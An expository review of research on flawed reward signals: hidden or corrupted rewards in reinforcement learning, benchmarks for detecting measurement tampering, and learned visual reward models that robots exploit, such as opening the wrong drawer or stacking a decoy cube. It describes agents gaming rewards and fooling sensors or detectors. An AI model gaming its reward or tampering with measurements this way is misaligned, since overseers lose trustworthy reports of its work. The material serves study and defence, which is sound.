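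Their algorithm explores without using rewards. At each step t it finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often, N times so far, and calculates

β = log t / N

If β is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm learns a separate set of values for reaching each combination, using a signal of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. No monitor can hide this signal, so the agent learns to reach the button even though pushing it loses points.

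The time spent exploring shrinks because log t grows slowly. By step t, the agent can have set out for any one destination at most (log t)/b + 1 times, where b is the threshold. If there are K combinations and each trip takes at most D steps on average, the expected share of time spent exploring is at most

K × D × [(log t)/b + 1] / t

With 100 combinations, trips of 20 steps and a threshold of 1, this limit is about 25% after 100,000 steps and 3% after a million. Exploration never stops completely, so the agent tries every combination infinitely often.

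Parisi and colleagues tested the method on several small grids with five kinds of monitor, including one that hid half of the nonzero rewards at random and one that required a correct sequence of penalized actions. They ran each method 100 times on every combination of grid and monitor, and only theirs found the best policy in the vast majority of runs on all of them. Even random hiding made purely optimistic agents settle on worse policies.

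The method's thoroughness would be a problem outside a simulation. To learn that stepping on a square loses it 10 points, the agent has to step there while monitored, and the algorithm sends it back from time to time. A real robot can't learn about a dangerous action this way unless its designers can tolerate the damage.

### Rewards that never appear

If the monitor never shows the reward for some action, the agent can't learn that action's value, however much it explores. Suppose an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to something it will never observe. Going left might lead to another snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent's experience would be the same either way. Problems like this are called *unsolvable*, because no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the best policy.

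In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) therefore aim for the policy that is best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In the example, the agent takes the gold. This also discourages sabotage, since an agent can't gain by moving to places where the reward has never been visible.

If the agent assumed the worst about unseen rewards too early, it would not discover those that are observable but hard to observe. The algorithm therefore devotes some episodes to looking for rewards it hasn't yet seen. In the other episodes, it assumes the worst about those rewards and otherwise acts on its estimates, with a bonus for actions it has tried only a few times. In the experiments, the number of search episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

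Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first limit on how long such learning takes. With high probability, the policy is close to the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of observing a reward, so it is 20 times larger for a monitor that works 5% of the time than for one that always works. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is too loose for setting the algorithm's parameters, which they tuned by hand for each environment.

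The new algorithm outperformed the earlier one by Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. On a grid where some squares carried a hidden 10-point penalty, it learned to avoid them even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. The earlier algorithm kept visiting these squares because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never received evidence to correct those guesses. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the earlier algorithm would also converge to the worst-case policy if it started with pessimistic guesses, so part of the difference comes from the starting values.

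Using a neural network to predict hidden rewards can work better than assuming the worst if hidden situations resemble visible ones. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) describes a simulated robot trained to water plants in a room where it received rewards only in the left half. A reward model trained on the left half supplied the missing rewards for the right. The robot watered plants properly on both sides, although the problem is formally unsolvable. The model's average squared error in the unmonitored half was 1.004 times its error in the monitored half.

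They then put cacti in the right half only. Watering a cactus took a point away, but the robot never saw the deduction. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. Cacti had a different code in its input, but nothing in the training data linked that code to a penalty. The ratio of the errors rose above two billion, mostly because the error in the monitored half was so close to zero.

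To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tended to agree for familiar plants and differ for new ones. They then trained one policy by repeatedly drawing ten of the models and improving the policy's result under the most pessimistic of them. The robot with a single model had watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, and the cautious policy cut this by about 80%. It also watered familiar plants 16–29% more often. This method works only if the models disagree, because the cautious policy would also have watered cacti if all 500 had made the same mistake about them.

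### When the readings are false

All these methods assume a truthful monitor, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave false rewards to future work. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), models false rewards by giving each state a true reward and a *corruption function*, which converts the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one of its examples, a household robot gets the highest possible reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits the sensor.

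Their first result is that without any assumption about the corruption, no robot can be guaranteed to learn to do well. Suppose a robot's reward reading is 1 in the shower and 0 while baking cakes. Both readings may be right, or both may be wrong, with cakes truly worth 1 and the shower worth 0. A robot that spends a share x of its time in the shower and the rest baking earns an average true reward of x per step in the first case and 1 − x in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one case it earns no more than 0.5, while a robot that knew the true rewards would earn 1.

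The general proof uses the same reversal. For any true reward R between 0 and 1, there is another possible world with true reward 1 − R and a corruption function that produces identical readings. Because the readings match, a policy behaves the same way in both worlds, and its total true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. Everitt and colleagues conclude that any policy's worst-case loss is at least half the worst-case loss of the worst possible policy.

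Limiting corruption to a few states does not protect an agent from large losses. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that knows some readings may be false and treats them only as evidence about the true reward. After exploring, it settles on whichever state now seems best, but the same readings could have occurred if that state were corrupted. They construct a set of problems with n states open to corruption, at most two of them corrupted, in which the agent loses 1 − 1/n per step in the worst case, or 0.9 out of a possible 1 when n is ten.

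The agent can learn the true reward if it can find out about a state without being in it. The shower spoils the reading that the robot receives while standing there, but a person in the hallway can still judge whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. Suppose that at most q states corrupt the feedback that an agent receives in them. The agent can then learn all the true rewards if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

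- it can observe that state's reward from a place known to be safe from corruption
- it can observe that state's reward from more than 2q places

Under the second condition, at most q of the reports are false, so most are true. If one place may be corrupted, three reports are enough. Once the agent has learned the true rewards, its average loss per step tends to zero, because the robot no longer gains anything from a high reading in the shower.

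This guarantee can fail if reports that can be corrupted together are counted as independent. For example, if three cameras send their pictures to one recorder, a robot that can alter the recorder can falsify all three reports. The theorem also assumes that being in one state doesn't corrupt the feedback received in another. A short circuit that ends when the robot leaves the shower fits this assumption, but permanent damage to the sensor doesn't, unless the model treats every later situation with the damaged sensor as a corrupted state.

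Everitt and colleagues also suggest a partial defence that needs no extra feedback. The agent chooses at random among all states with a high enough observed reward, rather than going to the one with the highest. If 100 states qualify and two are corrupted, it picks a corrupted one 2% of the time. The agent gives up some reward, and the method fails if few good states are available.

### Telling real success from faked success

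If an agent falsifies all the measurements at once, a majority vote confirms the false result, so a detector has to use information about how the readings were produced. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets to test whether language models could detect tampering this way. Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In one dataset, the outcome is whether a diamond is still safe in a vault, and the measurements come from sensors that someone may have tampered with.

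The detector can learn from a trusted set of examples, which has reliable labels but contains no tampering. For the remaining examples, it has only the text and the measurements. The detector is tested on cases where every measurement indicates success, and its AUROC measures how well it ranks the real successes above the faked ones.

A model that only predicts the measurements can't distinguish real success from tampering that makes every sensor report success, because it should predict success in both cases. Training a detector on the trusted set alone may not help either, since all the successes there are real and a detector that relies on the measurements makes no mistakes. If tampering sometimes affects only one sensor, so that the sensors disagree, a detector can be trained on those examples to recognise signs of tampering in the text. It may then also recognise cases in which tampering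 affected every sensor.

Roger and colleagues found methods for detecting tampering that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none reached the maximum possible performance. Their benchmarks also use fixed examples. An agent trained with such a detector in its reward would earn more reward from any tampering the detector missed, so the score on fixed examples could overstate how well the detector works after training.

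## Learned visual reward models in robotics

The benchmarks for measurement tampering tested detectors on fixed examples. Robotics researchers have gone a step further by training robots on the output of a learned judge and then measuring what the robots did. The judge is a *visual reward model*, a neural network that takes camera frames and usually a written instruction, and outputs a number. In the notation used so far, the frames are the readings z and the network is g, so

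m = g(z, instruction)

In a typical setup, a camera records a robot as it attempts a task. A program picks eight frames spread evenly over the attempt and passes them to a neural network with an instruction such as "open the middle drawer". The network outputs a probability that the robot succeeded, and the training algorithm uses it as the reward for the whole attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys other designs, including models that score progress throughout an attempt and models that pick the better of two videos.

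Any reward computed from frames sampled at intervals can miss a brief event that happens between them. For example, eight frames spread evenly over a 300-step attempt are about 43 steps apart.

### Replacing instruments with images

Before learned visual reward models, computing a reward on a real robot often required special equipment. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, cites thermal cameras for tracking fluids and purpose-built vision systems for tracking objects. Each new task needed its own equipment. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write that the usual alternatives were a person labelling every attempt or engineers tuning a formula by trial and error.

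A robot's built-in sensors often miss information that matters to its task. In one of Singh's experiments, a robot had to drape a cloth over a box. When the reward was based only on the gripper's distance from a goal position, the gripper moved there in a straight line and didn't drape the cloth. The reward couldn't reflect this failure because the gripper's position contains no information about the cloth, which a photograph would show.

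An early kind of visual reward, the *goal classifier*, needed no instruction. A user supplied images of the finished and unfinished task, and a network learned to tell them apart. The reward was the network's estimated probability that the current image showed success. In an example from Singh, a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier's output reached 1.0 although the robot had not solved the task, because the robot had learned an unusual way of moving its arm that did not appear in the images of the unfinished task.

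The arithmetic of an ideal classifier explains why this is easy to exploit. If it trains on equal numbers of goal and non-goal images, its output for an image is

p / (p + q)

where p is how often that image occurs among the goal images and q is how often it occurs among the others. For an arm position in neither set, both are zero and the training data don't determine the output. A real network still outputs some number, and reinforcement learning favours positions where that number happens to be high. This was a readout failure, since anyone looking at the image could tell that the object wasn't on the marker.

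Singh describes two remedies. The first alternates between training the robot on the current classifier and retraining the classifier with the robot's latest images as negatives. Once the robot adopts an odd position, q rises for that position and the reward falls. The user no longer has to supply negatives, but the method needs thousands of goal images. In the second remedy, the program occasionally picks an image from the robot's experience, and the user labels it as a success or a failure.

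The combined method needed about 80 goal images and 25 to 75 answers, and the robot learned each task in one to four hours. So few answers were enough because the questions were about images the robot was producing, and the people answering had all the information they needed. If they had been judging the hand that hovered in front of an object, their labels would have repeated the camera's error.

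### RoboReward and its artificial failures

A goal classifier works for one task, so each new task needs new images and answers. Lee and colleagues wanted one model for many tasks and robots. They started with a *vision-language model*, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. They trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters to score the end of an attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose a progress score after experiments on three simulated tasks, in which robots trained on learned progress scores improved nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, and robots trained on a learned yes-or-no score did much worse.

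The main difficulty was a shortage of failures, because public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures by changing the instructions paired with videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is at best a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. A smaller share of the data came from RoboArena, a collection of real robot tests with natural failures and human progress scores. The training set had about 45,000 examples.

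The larger model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error of 22 models on a human-checked test set, at 0.67 points. But its errors varied widely between robots, reaching 1.39 points on one two-armed system. Training the smaller model without the artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45, but hardly changed its error on RoboArena (0.81 with them and 0.80 without). Outside RoboArena, all the failures in the test set were artificial too, so part of the benefit may come from the match between the training and test data.

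Lee and colleagues then used the model to train a physical robot arm on two tasks. The table gives success rates across 20 trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model for reasoning about robots.

| Source of reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

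The learned reward clearly helped, though a person's labels were better. All these figures are success rates, so they don't show what the robots did in failed trials.

### Robometer and the wrong object

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with a RoboReward model, which frequently gave the top score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. These scores ended attempts too early and reinforced the mistakes.

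Robometer is a reward model that estimates both progress and the probability of success at each frame. It was trained on more than a million recordings, which include human demonstrations and cover 21 types of robot. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the target for progress at frame t is t/T. Failed attempts have no such scale, so the model also learned to choose which of two videos better follows an instruction. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task, and others show a video and a version of it that runs partly backwards. A third kind shows two different tasks and teaches the model to give no reward for the video that doesn't match the instruction.

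Liang and colleagues tested how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Training on progress alone gave a τ of 0.31, adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

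On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised an existing policy's success rate from 20% to 85% on one task, compared with 55% for RoboReward. The robot also learned to avoid moving the wrong object, an error visible on camera. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, so it may miss failures that depend on them until they become visible.

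### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually judge these models by their accuracy on recorded attempts. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of robots trained with it, and concluded that accuracy is an effective guide. However, they compared versions of one model at different stages of its training, on three tasks. Their result shows that a half-trained reward model is worse than a fully trained one, but even the best one could still make a rare and serious error.

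Luo and colleagues cite Fluri, Lang and colleagues' *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (2025) for the general point that a low error in training doesn't guarantee low *regret*, the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. A short calculation shows why. Let ε be the average size of the error, |m(x) − r(x)|, over the test attempts. Suppose a policy produces no attempt more than K times as often as it occurs in the test set. The average error under that policy is then at most Kε. If this holds for both the policy π₁ that is best by measured reward and the policy π₂ that is best by true reward, the earlier inequality for evaluation errors gives

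T(π₂) − T(π₁) ≤ E(π₁) − E(π₂) ≤ 2Kε

A small enough ε therefore guarantees low regret if K is limited. But training changes which attempts are common, so K can be large.

Suppose a reward model scores every attempt correctly, except that it gives 1 instead of 0 for opening the wrong drawer. If 1% of the test attempts do this, the average error is only 0.01. Suppose also that a robot can open the right drawer in 80% of attempts and the wrong one every time. Opening the wrong drawer earns more measured reward (1 compared with 0.8), but its true reward is 0, so the regret is 0.8. Here K is 100, because the robot now always does something that made up 1% of the test attempts.

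A reward model can also have a high average error and still improve a policy. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place video frames on an eleven-level scale from 0 to 1, using time within the video as the label. This training lowered its average error from 0.38 to 0.30. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven levels, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of about 0.27. A constant answer would teach a robot nothing, yet the model raised success rates above those from imitation alone. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress model may still be unsuitable for training.

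### When success and failure rise together

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported the most detailed test so far of what robots learn from these models. In their main task, the upper drawer of a cabinet was already partly open, and a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. They counted an attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and didn't complete the task. They determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which was a held-out measurement because Robometer received only camera frames.

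The arm started with a *diffusion policy*, a network that produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The policy had learned from demonstrations; it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. Each training run then consisted of 5,040 attempts. Some runs used Robometer's probability of success at the last frame as the reward, while others used different rewards, including the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy.

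| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer taught the robot to open the wrong drawer at least as much as the right one, but a developer who tracked only success would conclude that it had worked. Training on the completion signal raised only success, which rules out the task and the training algorithm as the cause of the wrong-drawer openings. After three more runs with each reward, for a total of eight each, wrong-drawer openings had increased more in every Robometer run than in any completion run. If the reward made no difference, complete separation in either direction would happen about twice in 13,000 times.

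Liang and colleagues' published method penalizes the robot for each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the probability passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It also passed the threshold earlier on average in the wrong-drawer attempts, at step 236 of 300 compared with step 295, so opening the wrong drawer avoided more of the step penalty.

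Luo and colleagues then ran some of the policies on a physical arm and cabinet, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials, which were divided among three training runs if the condition involved training.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

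The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures (95% interval 4 to 25 points), so the size of the difference is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The difference in success is too small to interpret.

### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

Before training, Robometer barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUROC of 0.539, little better than guessing, although it appeared to separate successes from failures well overall, with an AUROC of 0.850.

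The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures among the 512 initial attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in some other way, usually by making little progress. Robometer recognised these other failures easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is therefore

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In a second set of experiments, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, it did tend to rank wrong-drawer failures above successes. Across all attempts in that set, its AUROC was 0.372 between successes and wrong-drawer failures, but 0.813 overall.

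The average scores explain the effect on training. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Under the reweighting formula, both high-scoring outcomes should replace the low-scoring ones, and they did. In the second set of experiments, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes after training, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-drawer failure, and 50 changed from wrong-drawer failure to success. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because the rates of success and wrong-drawer failure had both already risen at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training.

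A second camera wouldn't obviously help either, because the frames already show which drawer moved. This is a readout failure, which Luo and colleagues identified by changing the instruction while keeping the frames the same. The table gives Robometer's average scores for two groups of attempts.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Opened the middle drawer | Opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
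| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The model distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but when the instruction names the top drawer, it still scores attempts that opened the middle drawer higher than attempts that opened the top one. Subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one would still produce a reward that favours the wrong drawer. The difference is 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07 for the middle drawer and 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02 for the top drawer.

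Robometer's training data may explain this mistake. Its examples of mismatched instructions pair videos from across the whole dataset, so most pairs probably differ in the scene or type of action, and the model rarely has to distinguish between similar objects. This could also explain why the robot in Liang and colleagues' experiment learned to avoid the wrong object, if the objects there were easier to tell apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. Altering instructions alone may not be enough, because RoboReward-8B was trained on many altered instructions and still made the same mistake with the top drawer.

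### A check before training

A developer can apply the formula before training because it needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy once, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

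They also tested the check on a second task, in which a simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. Another cube, the decoy, was either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. The check therefore had to compare the score for stacking the decoy with the score for stacking the correct cube, rather than with the score for some other failure.

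With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy was in that position. With the decoy there, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose to 88%. Testing only one arrangement could have led to the conclusion that the reward model was harmful or that it was harmless, depending on the arrangement chosen.

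A third experiment kept the target in the first position and mixed near-red and blue decoys in the second. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy so low that, averaged over both colours, the target's position scored higher. Because the policy applied the same position preference to both colours, the prediction was again that wrong stacks would not increase, and they again disappeared.

The check was correct in all nine studies. The table lists the average scores before training and the rate of wrong-object failures before and after training.

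| Task and reward | Wrong object | What it could replace | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
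| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, mixed decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

The rise from 14% to 16% in the fifth row matches what the true completion signal produced, so Luo and colleagues don't count it as an effect of the reward. They made seven of the nine predictions before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that used Robometer's plain success score.

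Nine correct predictions out of nine is a strong record, but the studies share only two tasks and a few starting policies. The check also requires knowing which attempts compete with each other. In the stacking task, wrong stacks scored above the average of all attempts in all three arrangements before the repair. Someone who used that average, which is the correct comparison for the drawers, would have predicted an increase each time and been wrong twice. Luo and colleagues avoided this mistake because they had studied how the policy chose a cube.

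A developer must also know which failure to look for. Once somebody has thought of wrong-drawer failures, a person could easily label them without a simulator by watching videos of the starting policy. On the physical robot's 120 initial trials, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too. A failure nobody has defined would be counted among the other failures.

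### Putting the other objects back

When the check gives a warning, Luo and colleagues change the reward to remove the score that the robot earns by moving an object the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, a program returns the simulation to the moment of each of the eight frames, puts every unnamed object back in its starting position, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot pulled the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm moving but the drawer staying in place.

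This reduced the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward then raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer failure rate by 1.9, about the same as training on the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained. On the physical robot, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer reward. Judged by retraining and then checking a held-out measurement, the repair closed the gap for these failures.

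Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back didn't help. After each of three such runs on the stacking task, the robot stacked the wrong cube in between 47 and 91 of 128 test attempts. The improvement therefore came from resetting the objects, not from a difference in the new images.

A simpler rule, which set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, failed. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes on the drawer task, the robot had also moved another drawer at least that far, so only three would have earned any reward. Training on this rule reduced wrong-drawer failures from 72 to 29 of 512 attempts, but also successes from 88 to 25. Resetting the objects works better because a robot that bumps the upper drawer on its way to the middle one still gets credit for the middle one.

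Another repair was closer to the one that used human answers to fix the goal classifier. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts with correct labels from the simulator, and used its estimate of success as the reward. Six training runs starting from the second policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. This method needs new labelled attempts for each task, a requirement that general reward models were meant to avoid.

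Resetting objects needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore each moment of an attempt and move objects individually. A robot training in a real kitchen has no saved states to restore. The physical tests used policies trained in simulation, so they show that the benefit carries over to hardware but not how to apply the repair when training there. The program also needs a list of the objects the instruction names, which is easy to make for three drawers but harder for an instruction such as "tidy the table".

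The repair also creates a blind spot. Every unnamed object goes back to its starting position before scoring, so a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer is scored on the same pictures as one that leaves the vase standing. The drawer results show a mild case of this. Under the repaired reward, the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 4.7 percentage points, and more than half of that rise came from attempts that also opened the middle drawer and so counted as successes. The completion signal led to a similar rise because it measures only the middle drawer. If the designers want the upper drawer left alone, they need another reward term, computed from the frames before the reset.

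## What adding cameras, sensors or tests achieves

Luo and colleagues could fix the blind spot in the drawer task's reward without adding a camera, because the frames already showed which drawer had moved. When the readings don't contain the needed information, as with a single camera pointed at a hovering hand, designers need another sensor.

### Why a new sensor can't hurt in principle

Suppose the existing sensors have the map h, and a designer adds a sensor with the map k. The grader then receives

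h⁺(s) = (h(s), k(s))

Two states that give the same readings under h⁺ also give the same readings under h, so the new sensor can split a set of aliased states but can't alias two states that the old sensors distinguished. The designer can ignore the new reading and keep the old reward, so the best reward computed from the larger set of readings is at least as good as the best one computed from the smaller set.

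Suppose that a front camera takes the same picture of a grasp (worth 1) and a hover (worth 0), and that half of these pictures show a grasp. The best score the grader can give is 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. If a side camera identifies grasps and hovers correctly 90% of the time, the grader can score them 0.9 and 0.1 instead, and the error falls to 0.09. The side camera's 90% accuracy no longer holds if the robot learns a hand position that looks like a grasp from both cameras.

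The argument also covers only the best possible computation, and designers have to use one they can actually build. Suppose one sensor estimates progress with a standard error of 1 and a new one with a standard error of 3, independently. A plain average of the two has a standard error of

√(1² + 3²)/2 ≈ 1.58

which is worse than the first sensor alone. Giving the new sensor a weight of only 0.1 reduces the error to 0.95, but this requires knowing how accurate each sensor is. Smocot and colleagues' soft robot arm may illustrate the danger, since adding strain sensors more than doubled the error of a filter that presumably trusted them too much.

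### Rules for combining scores

When each camera has its own score, the designer needs a rule to combine the scores into one reward. The table compares two rules, the average and the minimum, on three invented attempts.

| Attempt | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick that fools camera 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Honest partial progress | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
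| Honest success, camera 2 blocked by the arm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the reward is the average of the two cameras' scores, the trick still earns more than honest partial progress, so the second camera has not removed the exploit. Using the lower of the two scores instead makes the trick earn less. Averaging would also work with a third camera that the trick doesn't fool, because the trick's average score would fall to about 0.37.

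The minimum has a cost, however, because one mistaken camera is enough to reject a good attempt. If each of two cameras independently misses 10% of successes and the reward requires both to report success, it misses

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

With five cameras, the figure is 41%. A majority vote among three cameras misses only 2.8%, but any trick that fools two of them still passes.

Whether the stricter rule is worth rejecting more real successes depends on how often each camera accepts failures. If each accepts 20% of failures, requiring both to report success raises the gap in average reward between successes and failures (J = 1 − FP − FN) from 0.70 to 0.77. If each accepts only 5%, the rule lowers J from 0.85 to 0.81. These figures again assume independent errors. The rule is much more valuable than this against an exploit that reliably fools one camera.

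The first and third rows of the table have identical scores, so no rule that uses only the two scores can separate them. The images might separate them, since the robot's arm blocking the view looks different from a missed grasp. Scoring each camera separately discards this information, which is a readout failure.

### More cameras in learned robot rewards

*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rule for combining cameras matters. In a test of the original Robometer on 30 simulated attempts to pick up a cube, the best single camera gave a correlation of 0.79. Averaging its predictions with those of the worst camera lowered this to 0.43, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.50. Weighting cameras by how much they could see wasn't reliable either. On a peg-insertion task, it gave a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for equal weights.

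Their alternative is a version of Robometer that processes simultaneous frames from both cameras together before producing a score. For each image patch, it also receives the line in space along which the camera saw that patch. They trained it separately for each task and compared it with a Robometer adapted to the same task using ordinary images. The table gives the average error in predicted progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, when one camera stood far to the side.

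| Simulated task | One camera | Two cameras, averaged | Two cameras, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Averaging reduced the error on two tasks and slightly increased it on the other two, while the joint model reduced it on all four. In the cube-picking task, most of the joint model's improvement came from processing the frames together, since a joint model without the camera geometry already had an error of 0.037.

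The improvement was smaller on a physical arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. Kendall's τ between predicted and actual progress was 0.849 for the fixed camera and 0.844 for the wrist camera. Averaging raised it to 0.869, and the joint model raised it to 0.892.

These results don't show whether a second camera closes the gap or only moves it, because Tu and colleagues scored recorded attempts and trained no policy on the scores. The real recordings also contained no failed attempts, only demonstrations, some of which the researchers had reversed, frozen or partly rewound. The labels assumed steady progress over time. Such a test can show that two cameras track ordinary progress better than one, but not that the second camera would expose a policy that fools the first.

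In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) did train policies on a two-camera reward. Their model learned to rank pairs of states by the simulator's hand-written rewards, using one camera on the gripper and another elsewhere to reduce occlusion. They then trained agents from scratch on eight simulated tasks. The simulator supplied a true signal for success, and the camera model added an extra reward at each step of

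γφ(next images) − φ(current images)

where φ is the model's score and γ is the discount on later rewards. As in other rewards for changes in progress, the intermediate terms cancel over a run of T steps. The discounted extras add up to γᵀφ(last images) − φ(first images), so the agent gains little in the long run from a state that the cameras misjudge.

The theoretical guarantee behind this method may still apply when images show only part of the state, although Krack and colleagues caution that it doesn't. The intermediate terms cancel even if the cameras confuse some states, as long as each state always gets the same score. The protection also depends on the separate success signal, which a real robot would need another sensor to provide.

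Agents rewarded only for success failed to learn most of the eight tasks, which required either the camera-based reward or the hand-written one. Every method failed on one task, an assembly. But the agents received the objects' positions directly, and the researchers didn't repeat the training with one camera. The experiment shows that agents can learn a task from a two-camera reward, but not what the second camera contributed, so it too shows neither kind of gap.

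### What contact sensing could add

Krack and colleagues also found that their model couldn't identify the exact frame in which an object slipped from the gripper. The states just before and just after a slip can look almost the same but have very different rewards. A force sensor in the gripper's fingers would tell the two states apart.

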